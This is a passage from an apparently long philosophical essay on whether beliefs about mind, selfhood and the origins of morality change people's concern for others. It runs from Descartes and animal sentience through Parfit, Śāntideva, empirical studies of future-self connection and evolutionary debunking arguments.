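Harrison (1992), in *Descartes on Animals*, replies that the last phrase takes back most of the concession. Sensation in a bodily organ is a physical process that need not be conscious, as when a sleepwalker responds to his surroundings. In this sense, an animal's fear is the physical process that prepares it to run. Harrison also quotes a 1640 letter in which Descartes said that pain exists only in the understanding, and that animals have the outward movements that accompany pain in us but not pain properly speaking.

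Cottingham admitted that his reading clashes with Descartes's dualism. If everything is either mind or matter, and animals have no minds, an animal's hunger can only be muscles contracting. He thought Descartes was too muddled about consciousness to see the problem. The letter of 1640 makes this hard to believe, at least about pain. Cottingham is right that "machine" doesn't mean "unfeeling", but Descartes concluded that animals are unfeeling from a separate argument about souls.

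Descartes didn't claim to be certain that animals don't think. He told Henry More that nobody could prove it, because the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts. His English follower John Norris thought reason favoured the view that animals feel nothing, but he still asked people to treat them kindly in case reason was mistaken.

### The dogs at Port-Royal

Other followers apparently had no such doubts. The most famous report concerns the scholars around Port-Royal, a French abbey. They are said to have beaten dogs with indifference and laughed at anyone who pitied them, saying that the dogs were clocks and their cries were the noise of a small spring. They are also said to have nailed dogs to boards by the paws and cut them open alive to watch the blood circulate. *Roger du Plessis gives Antoine Arnaud the What-For*, a medievalist's blog post, reports that a Google Books search found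 the same English translation of this passage in more than 300 works.

All those books depend on one witness, Nicolas Fontaine. *Le manuscrit retrouvé des Mémoires de Nicolas Fontaine* (Mengotti-Thouvenin, 1995) traces the history of his memoirs. Fontaine joined Port-Royal in 1644, aged 20, and wrote the memoirs between 1696 and 1700. The editor who published them in 1736 worked from a faulty, incomplete copy, cut it heavily, and complained that it had no order or chronology. Fontaine's own manuscript has since turned up in a Paris library. Fontaine had also been secretary to Isaac Le Maistre de Sacy, who mocked the idea that animals are clocks, so he was close to the theory's opponents.

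Fontaine lived among these people, and vivisection was common at the time, so his report may well be true. But he names nobody in the passage, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Port-Royal* (1998) mentions a manuscript showing that not everyone there accepted Descartes's philosophy.

Fontaine also told a funnier story, which the blog post translates. The theologian Antoine Arnauld was arguing that animals are clocks when the Duke of Liancourt described two dogs that took turns working his kitchen spit. One day a dog hid when its turn came, and the servants fetched the other one. That dog barked, signalled with its tail for someone to follow, found the first dog in the attic and treated it roughly. "Are these clocks?" asked the duke, and Arnauld could only laugh.

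Even if Fontaine's report is accurate, the theory may not have caused the cruelty, since people who rejected it did much the same. Fausto (2018), in *A cadela sem nome de Descartes*, describes how the English scientist Robert Hooke opened a dog's chest and kept the animal alive by pumping air into its lungs with bellows. In 1664 he wrote to Robert Boyle that he was unlikely to repeat the experiment, "because of the torture of the creature", but he repeated it three years later. The Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno admitted that he hated causing animals such prolonged pain, but he kept experimenting on them. He wished the Cartesians could convince him that animals had no souls. According to a historian Fausto cites, such men usually justified their work by the Christian belief that God had put animals under human authority.

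Steno's wish suggests that the theory could relieve an experimenter of guilt, but guilt hadn't stopped Steno from experimenting. Descartes recommended his view partly because it cleared people of any suspicion of crime when they killed or ate animals. The doctrine probably made less difference to dogs on the dissecting table than its reputation suggests. It may have had more effect on people who would otherwise have objected, like those whose pity the scholars at Port-Royal are said to have mocked.

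### A materialist's case for kindness

In *Man a Machine* (1748), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie praised Descartes for proving that animals are pure machines, but thought he should have said the same about people. He suspected that Descartes had added the immaterial soul only to get the theory past the theologians. La Mettrie saw no contradiction between being a machine and being able to feel, think and tell right from wrong. He admitted that he couldn't explain how matter comes to feel, but added that nobody could explain how it comes to move either.

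Descartes called animals unfeeling because he thought they were machines. But if people are machines too, and people suffer, then being a machine is no evidence that a dog doesn't suffer.

La Mettrie also expected the theory to make people kinder. He wrote that a materialist convinced that he is only a machine or an animal "will not maltreat his kind", and will pity the wicked without hating them because he sees them as badly made. The prediction resembles Spinoza's, and the experiments on belief in free will give it only modest support.

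His argument relies on more than mechanism. The materialist treats others well because he sees how similar they are to him and because he follows a natural law against doing to others what he would not want done to himself. Someone without those two beliefs could accept that people are machines without drawing any moral conclusion. Millidge's theory of empathy depends on similarity in much the same way.

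La Mettrie's materialist pardons people's defects, but he thinks that those whom nature has favoured deserve more respect than those it has treated badly. Seeing people as products of nature therefore leads him both to pity a badly made man and to respect him less. The brother might likewise stop blaming the man for his temper and start thinking of him as an inferior specimen.

### When a mechanism is evidence of feeling

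Boiling a lobster alive is cruel only if lobsters can suffer. The first draft of Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covered all vertebrates other than humans, including fish, but no invertebrates, according to the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023). The government commissioned a review of the evidence on two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps).

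Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) drew on more than 300 studies for their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. They defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings, including pain, pleasure, hunger and warmth, and used eight criteria to assess how likely an animal was to have it. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* lists the criteria. The first two are whether the animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli, and whether it has brain regions that combine information from different senses.

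With these criteria, the reviewers treated certain mechanisms as signs that an animal may feel something, reversing the old inference that a mechanism means nothing is felt. Nociceptors alone would be weak evidence, since they could drive a simple reflex like the one that pulls a hand off a hot kettle. The reviewers therefore also looked at behaviour, asking whether an animal weighs the risk of injury against a reward, tends its injuries, learns to avoid what hurt it, and values painkillers when injured.

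An animal that does these things does them through its nervous system, so its behaviour is as mechanical as any reflex. But unlike Dennett's digger wasp, the animal adjusts to its circumstances. The Duke of Liancourt made a similar point about his dogs. Flexible behaviour doesn't prove that an animal feels anything, which is why the reviewers spoke of evidence and probability.

They concluded that the law should treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. On 19 November 2021 the government confirmed that it would extend the bill to both groups, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reported.

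Requiring evidence of a mechanism can also leave animals unprotected when nobody has looked for it. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs for years but have barely studied shrimps, so they have found little evidence that shrimps feel pain. The reviewers advised against protecting only the well-studied species. Doctors had taken early findings about newborns' undeveloped brains as proof that newborns couldn't feel pain, and babies went without anaesthetics while doctors waited for better evidence.

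## Does giving up belief in a lasting self widen concern for others?

If a person is only a body and a stream of experiences, there may be no self that lasts from one year to the next. Someone can doubt that such a self exists and still accept that pain is real, unlike the surgeons who doubted that newborns felt pain and operated on them without anaesthetic. Doubting the self could weaken care, since there would seem to be less of a person to care about. Some philosophers have argued the opposite, that people put themselves first partly because they believe in a lasting self and would care more about others if they gave up that belief.

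The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, reported that giving it up had done this to him.

### Turning into Greta Garbo

Most people assume that any future person either is them or isn't, even if nobody can tell which. To test this, Parfit imagined a range of operations on himself. In the first, surgeons do nothing, and he wakes up as usual. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at 30. The person who wakes up has eyes a little more like hers, a few apparent memories of her life and a liking for acting that Parfit lacked. In each later operation, the surgeons replace more cells. In the last, they destroy Parfit's brain and body and build a copy of Garbo from new matter.

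Parfit clearly survives the first operation but not the last. If he must either survive or die in each operation, there must be two neighbouring operations, one he survives and one that kills him, even though they differ by only a few cells and one small psychological change. Nobody could discover where the line between survival and death is. Asking the patient wouldn't help, because people can be wrong about who they are, especially after surgeons have altered their memories.

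A sharp line would make sense if each person had a soul, or something like one, that was either present or absent. Parfit thought there could have been evidence for such a thing, but he found no good evidence for it and much against it. Memory and character seem to depend on the brain, which surgeons could in principle replace bit by bit. He concluded that there is no sharp line, and that in the middle of the range, whether the patient is "really" Parfit is an empty question, because someone who knows which cells and memories remain knows everything there is to know.

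This view is reductionism about personal identity, and it doesn't deny that people exist. Parfit compares a person to a nation, which exists even though its existence involves only its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

He also concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. A future person can have more or less of this connection. We could pick a point in the range and call everyone beyond it a new person, but it would be irrational to dread the operation just past that point as death and face the one just before it calmly.

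### From less self-concern to more concern

Parfit wrote that when he believed in a deeper self, his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared and he felt that "other people are closer." He cared less about his own future and his death, and more about the lives of others.

Parfit called this a psychological effect, and said that other people might react differently. The philosopher David Hume fell into gloom over his own sceptical arguments, and recovered by dining and playing backgammon with his friends. Parfit himself expected always to have some doubts, which he compared to the fear he felt when he looked down from the top of a skyscraper, even though he knew he was in no danger.

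Whether reductionism gives anyone a reason to feel differently is a separate question. According to what Parfit calls the Extreme Claim, it leaves us no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. The philosopher John Perry held a view of this kind. He thought that I have the same reason to prevent my own future pain as a stranger's, and a further reason only if my pain would interfere with my plans. According to the Moderate Claim, psychological connections are a reason for special concern. These connections usually weaken over the years, so a man of thirty might reasonably care somewhat less about himself at eighty. Parfit thought both claims were defensible and knew of no argument that refuted either.

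Neither claim implies that anyone should care more about other people. If the brother accepts the Extreme Claim and stops putting his own old age ahead of the man's, he could come to care equally about the two of them by caring more about the man or by caring less about himself.

Someone who gives up belief in a lasting self might even end up caring less about both himself and others. One could defend special concern for oneself by comparing it with a parent's concern for a child, which doesn't require the two to be the same person. Parfit rejects this defence because a supporter of the Extreme Claim could ask why the parent should care now about what will happen to the child later, since the child has no deeper self either. Perry avoids this result only by assuming that we have a reason to prevent a stranger's pain, a reason that reductionism doesn't supply.

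### Suffering without an owner

A much older argument tries to supply it. Śāntideva was an Indian Buddhist monk who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably lived between the late seventh and mid-eighth centuries. He wrote a long poem about the path of the bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening in order to free all beings from suffering. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, examines three of its verses, which many readers have taken to argue from *anātman*, the doctrine that there is no self, to equal concern for everyone. The argument goes roughly as follows:

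1. A person is a series of mental and physical events, and a series or collection isn't real in its own right, any more than an army is.
2. Nobody, therefore, really owns any suffering.
3. If suffering has no owner, there is no relevant difference between "my" suffering and "yours".
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
5. We should therefore prevent all suffering, wherever it occurs.

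Śāntideva leaves his opponent one alternative, to prevent no suffering at all, not even the opponent's own, and he assumes that nobody will choose it. He thinks suffering should be prevented because of what it is like. A translation published by the Tsadra Foundation reads, "Since pain is pain, it is to be dispelled."

Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that a later, anonymous editor appears to have added the verses on ownerless suffering to Śāntideva's poem. Scholars also disagree about whether these three verses are an argument. Lele, in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva’s Ethics*, holds that claims about reality serve as premises for ethical conclusions in the poem. Harris suspects that the verses were an exercise for the reader and not a proof, partly because he can't find a version of the proof that works. In a later chapter, *Altruism in the Charnel Ground*, he adds that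 the verses appear among meditations.

### Is anyone left to care about?

Buddhists of Śāntideva's time distinguished what exists ultimately from what exists by convention. A table exists by convention, as a useful way of talking about its parts, and so does a person. This resembles Dennett's and Sellars's idea that a human being can be described both as a person and as a physical system, but the Buddhists regarded only the description in terms of parts as ultimately true.

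Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, thought the distinction made the argument fail. He pointed out that I can put myself ahead of my neighbour Archibald as long as I can tell us apart, and I can do that if we both exist by convention. He concluded that Śāntideva must deny that persons exist even by convention, which would leave no bodhisattva to give help and nobody to receive it. *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* (Wetlesen 2002) explains that Williams thought the argument destroyed the way of life it was meant to support. Williams also thought that the idea of a pain nobody feels makes no sense.

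But telling two people apart isn't enough to justify treating them differently. An employer can tell his male and female staff apart, but that doesn't entitle him to pay the women less. Harris, following the scholar Barbra Clayton, reads Śāntideva as making a similar point. Śāntideva can accept that Archibald and I are different conventional persons and still ask why the difference should matter morally.

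Siderits (2000) also defended Śāntideva in *The Reality of Altruism*, a review of Williams's book. On Harris's reading, Siderits holds that pains are ultimately real and ultimately bad, although nobody ultimately has them. Treating a series of events as one person is a useful fiction because it helps to prevent pain. For example, I am better placed than anyone else to prevent disease in my gums, so it makes sense for me to look after my own teeth. But if I could prevent more pain by giving up some of my own comfort, the fiction would no longer be a reason to put myself first.

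According to Harris, Wetlesen instead interprets Śāntideva's bodhisattva as having a self wide enough to include other people. Such a person would still care about somebody, but would have to stop thinking of other people's troubles as belonging only to those people. Harris finds nothing in the three verses to support Wetlesen's interpretation.

Harris thinks Siderits's version fails too. If the close links between me now and me next year give me a reason to prevent my pain next year, they also seem to give me a reason to put that pain ahead of someone else's. If they don't, it is unclear why I should prevent anyone's future pain. Everyone may agree that suffering should be prevented, but that agreement may depend on the belief in lasting people, which everyone also holds. Śāntideva can't use the absence of a self to discredit the common belief that we may put ourselves first without also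 calling into question the common belief that we should help others. Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only in flashes unconnected to any other experience, and he has no idea whether anyone ought to prevent it.

Such flashes are hard to interpret. But people who pity a baby in pain seem to be responding to somebody who is suffering now, usually without thinking about who the baby will be in thirty years. Parfit's view doesn't deny that this somebody exists. Williams's charge is therefore much more damaging to a view that denies people exist than to a reductionist view like Parfit's. Harris's objection is harder to answer. If the links between a person's present and future matter enough to justify worrying about the man's next winter, they matter enough for the brother to worry more about his own next winter.

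Parfit discussed another way concern might fall, suggested by the philosopher Vinit Haksar. If no individual really persists, Haksar asked, why should suffering trouble us so much? Part of what makes suffering terrible is that the same person keeps suffering. One man sleeping badly for two months seems worse than sixty people having one bad night each, but if suffering is bad only at the moment it occurs, perhaps it isn't. Parfit found this plausible as far as it went, but pointed out that people suffer more when they know their suffering will continue. The man lies awake partly because he expects to lie awake tomorrow, and reductionism doesn't make that any less unpleasant.

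Reductionism might also change what people care about. Suppose we can help only one of two people. We would relieve more suffering by helping the first, but the second has suffered more in the past. Many people would help the second, to make the two lives more equal. Parfit thought a reductionist might prefer to help the first, just as we wouldn't allow more suffering today to even out the histories of two nations. He thought reductionism makes this choice more plausible but doesn't require it. Someone who chose this way might do more good, but their care for particular people might give way to a wish for there to be less suffering.

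### Did concern ever rest on a deep self?

The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks that reductionism should change very little, because ordinary concern never depended on a deeper self. People care about themselves, their families and their friends without first working out what a person is. The brother didn't need to conclude that the man had a soul before worrying about him. If there is no soul, some people have misunderstood the nature of what they cared about, but the man still exists and can't sleep.

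Parfit argued that if being the same person just consists in certain connections, only the connections can matter. Johnston replied that the connections might in turn consist in the movements of particles, none of which matters in itself, so by the same reasoning nothing would matter. He preferred to say that the person matters, and that the processes that make up the person's life matter because they are part of it.

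Parfit later answered that his argument applied only when one fact is merely a redescription of others. Whether the patient in the middle of the Garbo range is "the same person" is that kind of fact, but whether the patient is in pain is not. This answer avoids the conclusion that nothing matters. But it doesn't show that ordinary concern ever depended on a deeper self, and nobody has undergone the operations that trouble our idea of a person. If Johnston is right, becoming reductionists gives us no less reason to care about ourselves and no more reason to care about others. Parfit's feelings about his glass tunnel might then have had more to do with Parfit himself than with reductionism.

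### Giving away next year's money

Psychologists have tested whether people become more generous when they feel less connected to their future selves. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013), in *Selfless giving*, entered 125 adults in a lottery with a one-in-four chance of winning $6. They decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to Save the Children. Some would receive the money in a week and others in a year. Participants also rated how similar their personality, beliefs, values and goals would be in a year. Among those who would be paid in a year, people who expected to change more gave more (r = −0.26 between expected similarity and giving). Among those who would be paid in a week, the two were almost unrelated (r = 0.04).

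A second study, with 155 adults, tried to change people's expectations. Some participants read about research suggesting that people's characteristics change over time, and others read that they remain stable. To strengthen the effect, the researchers also asked the first group how easily they could think of ten reasons why their own identities would stay the same, which is difficult, and asked the second group about only two. Participants led to expect change gave significantly more to charity than the others when the money was a year away, but about the same when it was a week away.

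A third study, with 140 students, used only the reading passages and showed the same pattern. The students also chose between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later. Those who had read that people change chose the later payment about 18 times out of 32, compared with about 22 times for the others. Less patient students gave more to charity when the money was a year away. Bartels and colleagues concluded that people who feel disconnected from their future selves give more because they value those selves less.

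If that is correct, the students may not have come to care more about children in need. They could keep the money or give it to the children, so a student who lost interest in keeping it would give more even if her feelings about the children stayed the same. The third study measured empathic concern, but at least two weeks before the students read the passages, so it can't show whether reading them increased that concern. Similarly, believing that he himself will change might persuade the brother to promise the man part of next year's bonus without making him more willing to lend the man money on Friday.

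A weaker tie to one's future self could also make people behave worse. Bartels and colleagues mention research in which people who felt more connected to their future selves behaved less unethically towards others. Someone who doesn't much care what happens to him next year has less reason to worry about being caught, or about losing his friends' goodwill.

In a fourth study, 68 people listed the ten people closest to them, leaving out partners and children. They then imagined dividing $155 between one of these people now and themselves in the future. They tended to give more when they felt more connected to the other person than to their future selves. Chicago Booth puts the difference at $10 to $20. Participants might simply have been more generous to the friends they liked best. But if giving depends on feeling similar, a weaker sense of self would do little for strangers who seem very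 different from us.

These experiments concerned changes in personality and values, which even someone who believes in an unchanging soul could expect, so participants did not have to give up the idea of a lasting self. The experiments were also small, and in the first one the difference between a week and a year narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Early experiments on free will produced clear effects too, but other researchers struggled to repeat them.

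### Monks, nuns and a dose of medicine

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) studied people who reject the idea of a lasting self. They compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, lay Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. Buddhist philosophers teach that fear of death and selfishness depend on the illusion of a self, so the researchers expected the monastics to be the least afraid of death and the most generous.

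| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (not religious) |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
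| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |

The first two columns come from 520 people and the third from 1,585. The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else, and 95 per cent of them said this belief helped them cope with the prospect of death. Yet they were much more afraid of the self's destruction than any other group. Nichols and colleagues also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer, and their answers averaged only 2.23. But when the researchers included other fears about death, such as what would happen to their families, the monastics' overall scores were similar to those of most other groups.

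The last column comes from a question that 1,181 people answered. They imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months, and a single dose of medicine that would give them six months more. If they didn't take it, a stranger with the same disease would get it. They chose who should have the medicine for different amounts of time the stranger might gain, from a month or less to more than five years. Nearly three-quarters of the monastics said they would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years.

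These results count against a simple version of Parfit's hope, but they don't show that denying the self makes people selfish. Bhutanese and lay Tibetan Buddhists also tended to reject a core self, and they were no more afraid of its destruction than the Americans were. Something else about monastic life, or about who chooses it, may explain the difference. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics may have thought their own lives would do more good than a stranger's, or may have answered more honestly than others, though they have no particular reason to believe the monastics were more honest. The choice about giving away medicine was also hypothetical.

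The monastics may also have accepted the doctrine without fully believing it. When the researchers asked how much of their personality, tastes, beliefs and values would remain in five years, every one of them answered zero. Few people change that much in five years, and monastic life seems unlikely to make them do so, so they were probably stating the doctrine rather than predicting how much they would change.

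Nichols and colleagues think that memory preserves people's sense of self whatever they believe. In his autobiography, the Tibetan saint Milarepa describes returning home, finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags, and feeling overwhelming grief, which he evidently remembers as his own. People who feel like the same person throughout their lives, but have learned that no self will survive death, may be especially afraid of dying. The monastics did believe in life after death as strongly as the other religious groups, but a Buddhist can believe in rebirth without expecting a self to continue.

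Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that people acquire from teaching and an innate sense of self, and hold that argument can remove only the first. None of the monastics in the study had meditated long enough to count as experienced meditators, so the results aren't evidence about people who claim to have lost the innate sense. Most people who learn from neuroscience that they have no lasting self are probably more like these monks and nuns, and may still want the medicine even if they find the argument convincing.

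## Does learning where our caring came from give us a reason to stop?

The Buddhist case against selfishness is that it rests on a false belief about the self. Another kind of argument is based only on where a feeling came from.

In the month before he went to the manager, Graham spent most nights in a chair beside his daughter's hospital bed. He thought he was there because she was frightened. Suppose that one night he read an article about parental love. It explained that parents who couldn't bear to leave a sick child had more surviving descendants than parents who could, so natural selection spread the tendency. It also said that hormones his body produced around the time of her birth had helped him bond with her.

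Natural selection explains why human fathers tend to sit up with sick children, but Graham's reason for sitting up with his daughter is that she is frightened. He can accept the article and still be right about that. Suppose Graham learned that the hospital had mixed up two babies and she carried none of his genes. Selection favoured parental love because it usually helped to spread the parents' genes, which his love for her would not do. If spreading his genes were his reason for staying, the news would remove it. But she would be just as frightened, and he would probably stay.

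The article might still trouble him. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street imagines that people had evolved more like lions. Men would often have felt that the situation called for killing children who weren't their own, and women wouldn't have held it against them. Graham might then have felt very differently about the girl in the bed, and been just as sure he was right.

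### Genes and the sense of duty

A debunking argument uses the origin of our caring to challenge our justification for it. Ruse and Wilson (1986) gave an early version in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, arguing that people cooperate better when their genes deceive them into believing in an objective morality that binds everyone. On their account, inherited biases in how the mind develops make some actions feel right and others wrong. Their main example is sibling incest. Children who live closely together before about age six seldom feel much sexual attraction to each other later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim. This inhibition prevents inbreeding, but most societies that disapprove of incest haven't known that inbreeding causes disease.

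Ruse, a philosopher, and Wilson, a biologist, concluded that there are no moral truths outside human nature. Such truths would be redundant, because people would have the same moral feelings without them. An intelligent species with a different history might feel certain that cannibalism was right. If moral truths existed independently of both species, we would have no reason to assume that we had evolved to know them and the cannibals hadn't.

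Richard Joyce reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). According to a review by the philosopher Peter Singer (2006), Joyce argues that natural selection favoured people who experienced morality as an authority outside themselves. Someone who feels guilty about letting a friend down may return favours more reliably than someone who doesn't. Evolution also gave people the ability to do arithmetic, but that ability helped them because it gave the right answers. Anyone who saw three leopards enter a thicket and two leave, and concluded that it was safe to go in, would have had fewer descendants. A sense of duty could help people keep their friends whether or not they really had any duties. Joyce infers that nobody is justified in holding moral beliefs, though some of those beliefs might be true.

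Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the pattern that such arguments share. Applied to Graham, it goes roughly like this:

1. Graham believes he ought to look after his daughter because evolution disposed people to believe such things.
2. The process that gave people this disposition does not track the truth about what they ought to do.
3. Graham is therefore not justified in believing that he ought to look after her.

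The conclusion is about a belief, but Graham also loves his daughter, and he didn't come to love her by reasoning from a moral principle. The argument is a bigger threat to someone like the benefits officer who stayed late for a claimant out of duty alone. If Joyce convinced him that his belief in that duty was unjustified, he might stop staying late. Joyce would advise him to keep the idea of duty as a useful fiction. Kahane points out that this advice assumes people still have practical reasons to adopt the fiction. A broader debunking argument could call those reasons into question too.

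### What Street's dilemma attacks

Street's argument is broader because it covers every judgement about what is good or worth doing, including the judgement that a child's life is valuable. Its target is realism about value, the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Vavova says in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that realism is the usual target of evolutionary debunking arguments.

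Street asks realists how evolution is related to these independent truths. If they answer that there is no relation, then evolution has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat whose crew hopes to reach Bermuda, and it would be extraordinary luck if our values had ended up matching the truths. Careful thought wouldn't fix this, because people can only test their values against their other values, which evolution has also influenced.

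Realists might answer instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who felt drawn to protect their children were more likely to protect them, and so left more descendants. Adding that children's lives are valuable independently of what anyone feels explains nothing further. She compares protective feelings to the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, because both link a situation to a useful response, though people can think about their values and revise them.

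Street thinks realism is mistaken, not that nothing is valuable. On the kind of view she prefers, what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, however they came to have them. She illustrates it with a version in which people test each of their attitudes against the others. People can still be wrong. A man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would drop that view after examining it in the light of everything else he values. Graham's love for his daughter would almost certainly survive such an examination, so he has good reason to look after her. Natural selection helped give him the attitudes he started with, but on this view that is no objection to them.

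This defence of Graham's care limits the criticism he can make of people with different attitudes. If people who had evolved like lions examined all their attitudes and still saw nothing wrong with killing other men's children, they would be making no mistake by their own standards. Graham would have no reason to become like them, and he could do his best to stop them, but he couldn't claim they had overlooked a fact.

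Kahane reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that debunking arguments work only if there are truths about value that are independent of what we care about, since only then could evolution have left us with mistaken beliefs about them. Someone who thinks that values depend on our deepest concerns has no reason to worry about this kind of mistake.

A realist could also dispute the account of where our values came from. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes recognise good reasons, and this helps to explain what they believe, a purely causal account of their moral beliefs will be incomplete, as it would be for their mathematical beliefs. The paper doesn't show that people do recognise such reasons. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary claims that Street and Joyce rely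 on are plausible, and Street herself calls hers speculative. Kahane thinks realists would gain little if our values had arisen by random genetic drift, since drift is even less likely than selection to lead to the truth. He takes more seriously the objection that values differ too much between cultures for evolution to explain them all.

### Which origins discredit an attitude?

Every belief has causes, so a belief isn't unjustified just because it has one. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx developed his ideas about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease. Even if that were true, anyone rejecting the ideas would still have to find fault with the arguments for them. But if someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, and later remembers doing so, she should give the belief up, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was.

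Kahane adds that a bad influence may explain how a belief began without explaining why someone still holds it. Perhaps the disease first made Marx interested in alienation, and he later found good reasons for his views. The same distinction applies to affection, which people can also acquire in disreputable ways.

Suppose a widow grows fond of a surgeon who writes to her every night about his late wife. The police then tell her that the surgeon is really several men in an office working from a script. She has a reason to stop caring about him, because the grief and kindness that moved her never existed. In Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, friends trick Beatrice and Benedick by arranging for each to overhear that the other is secretly in love. The two discover the trick at the end of the play and marry anyway, which seems reasonable. Deception helped start both attachments, but only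 the widow's still depends on something false.

Graham is more like Benedick. Hormones may have attached him to his daughter before he knew anything about her, but they didn't give him a false story about her. He now knows her well, and she really is frightened. His love might well mislead him about other things. Kahane's example of a biased belief comes from a doting mother, who thinks whatever her son does is admirable and would think the same if he did the opposite. If Graham is convinced that his daughter is the cleverest child on the ward, learning about parental love should make him doubt that, but it gives him no reason to love her less.

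Ruse and Wilson would say that Graham is deceived after all, since his genes make his obligations seem objective. If they are right, discovering this would matter only to the extent that his concern depends on believing his obligations are objective, and it probably depends on that very little. It would be odd for a father to feel relieved and leave his daughter because he learned that no moral law required him to comfort her.

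Debunking arguments also fail to support the selfish conclusion people sometimes draw from them. Kahane discusses the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter, who point out that evolution makes animals care more about their own pain and death than about those of others. If an evolutionary origin discredits Graham's concern for his daughter, it also discredits his concern for his own sleep. And even if he isn't justified in believing that he ought to stay with her, that doesn't justify him in believing that he may leave.

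Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude was neutral, except that it prevents us from treating the attitude's popularity as evidence that it is justified. Kahane thinks this is too weak. If a belief about value rests only on intuition, explaining the intuition away could leave the belief with no support. The beliefs that pain is bad and that other people's pain matters may both rest only on intuition. Kahane accepts that someone could reply that we are more certain of some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun, than of the premises of any debunking argument. But he warns that this feeling of certainty might have a debunking explanation too.

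### Love that needs no reasons

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would deny that Graham's love needed any support. According to The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love*, he thought that our love for our children gives them a special worth for us, whatever their merits. On his view, that love isn't a response to value we have noticed in them. Loving someone partly means treating that person's interests as reasons to act, so Graham's love creates his reason to sit in the chair. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* lists the features he considered essential to love, including disinterested concern for the other person's welfare and the fact that we don't choose whom we love. The paper argues that his account misses what is distinctive about romantic love, but Frankfurt's own model was parents' love for their children.

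If he is right, a debunking argument can't undermine Graham's love for his daughter. Such an argument can undermine a belief by showing that the believer lacks good grounds for it, but Graham never had grounds for loving her and didn't need them. This resembles Strawson's claim that our attitudes toward people need no outside justification. Learning about hormones might still cause Graham's love to fade, as exhaustion might, but it wouldn't give him a reason to stop loving her.

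Frankfurt's view, however, makes Graham's reasons depend heavily on his love. If his love faded, the girl in the bed would still be ill and frightened, and most people would say he still had a reason to comfort her. A nurse who doesn't love her has a reason too. So love may explain why Graham has special reasons to put her first, but some of his reasons to comfort her seem to come from her illness and fear.

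Bernard Williams thought that reflection could do harm without refuting anything. His fullest account of ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, is *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Much of it concerns thick concepts, such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude, which both describe and evaluate. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* uses the example of infidelity. To call someone unfaithful is to criticise them, but the charge is false if they never went back on an agreement. People who use such concepts can therefore know things about ethics. Williams warned that reflection may lead them to abandon a concept and so lose what they knew through it.

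For example, the man knows that Graham was disloyal to him. Suppose Graham reads a lot of evolutionary biology and starts to describe what he did as defecting from a reciprocal relationship. This may be accurate, but it doesn't imply that he did anything wrong, since defecting is a move in a game and sometimes the best one. Graham no longer uses the word "disloyal", which told him both what he had done and what was wrong with it, even though nothing he read showed that the word didn't apply to him.

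People don't have to let one vocabulary replace the other, and some concepts are worth dropping. For example, a family that stops thinking in terms of its honour may treat its daughters better. Williams's warning is a reason to notice which concepts people are dropping and why, not a reason to avoid biology.

### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis feared a more complete loss. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he defended an objective moral order, which he called the Tao, and argued that people who treat values as mere products of nature will end up with nothing to guide them. He imagined future scientists, the "conditioners", who know how conscience develops and can decide what kind later generations will have.

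At first the conditioners may feel a duty to do humanity good. But they know that their sense of duty comes from processes they now control, and they must decide whether people should keep having it. Lewis wrote that "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He expected them to fall back on their desire for pleasure, because nobody had claimed that this desire was objective, so no explanation could discredit it.

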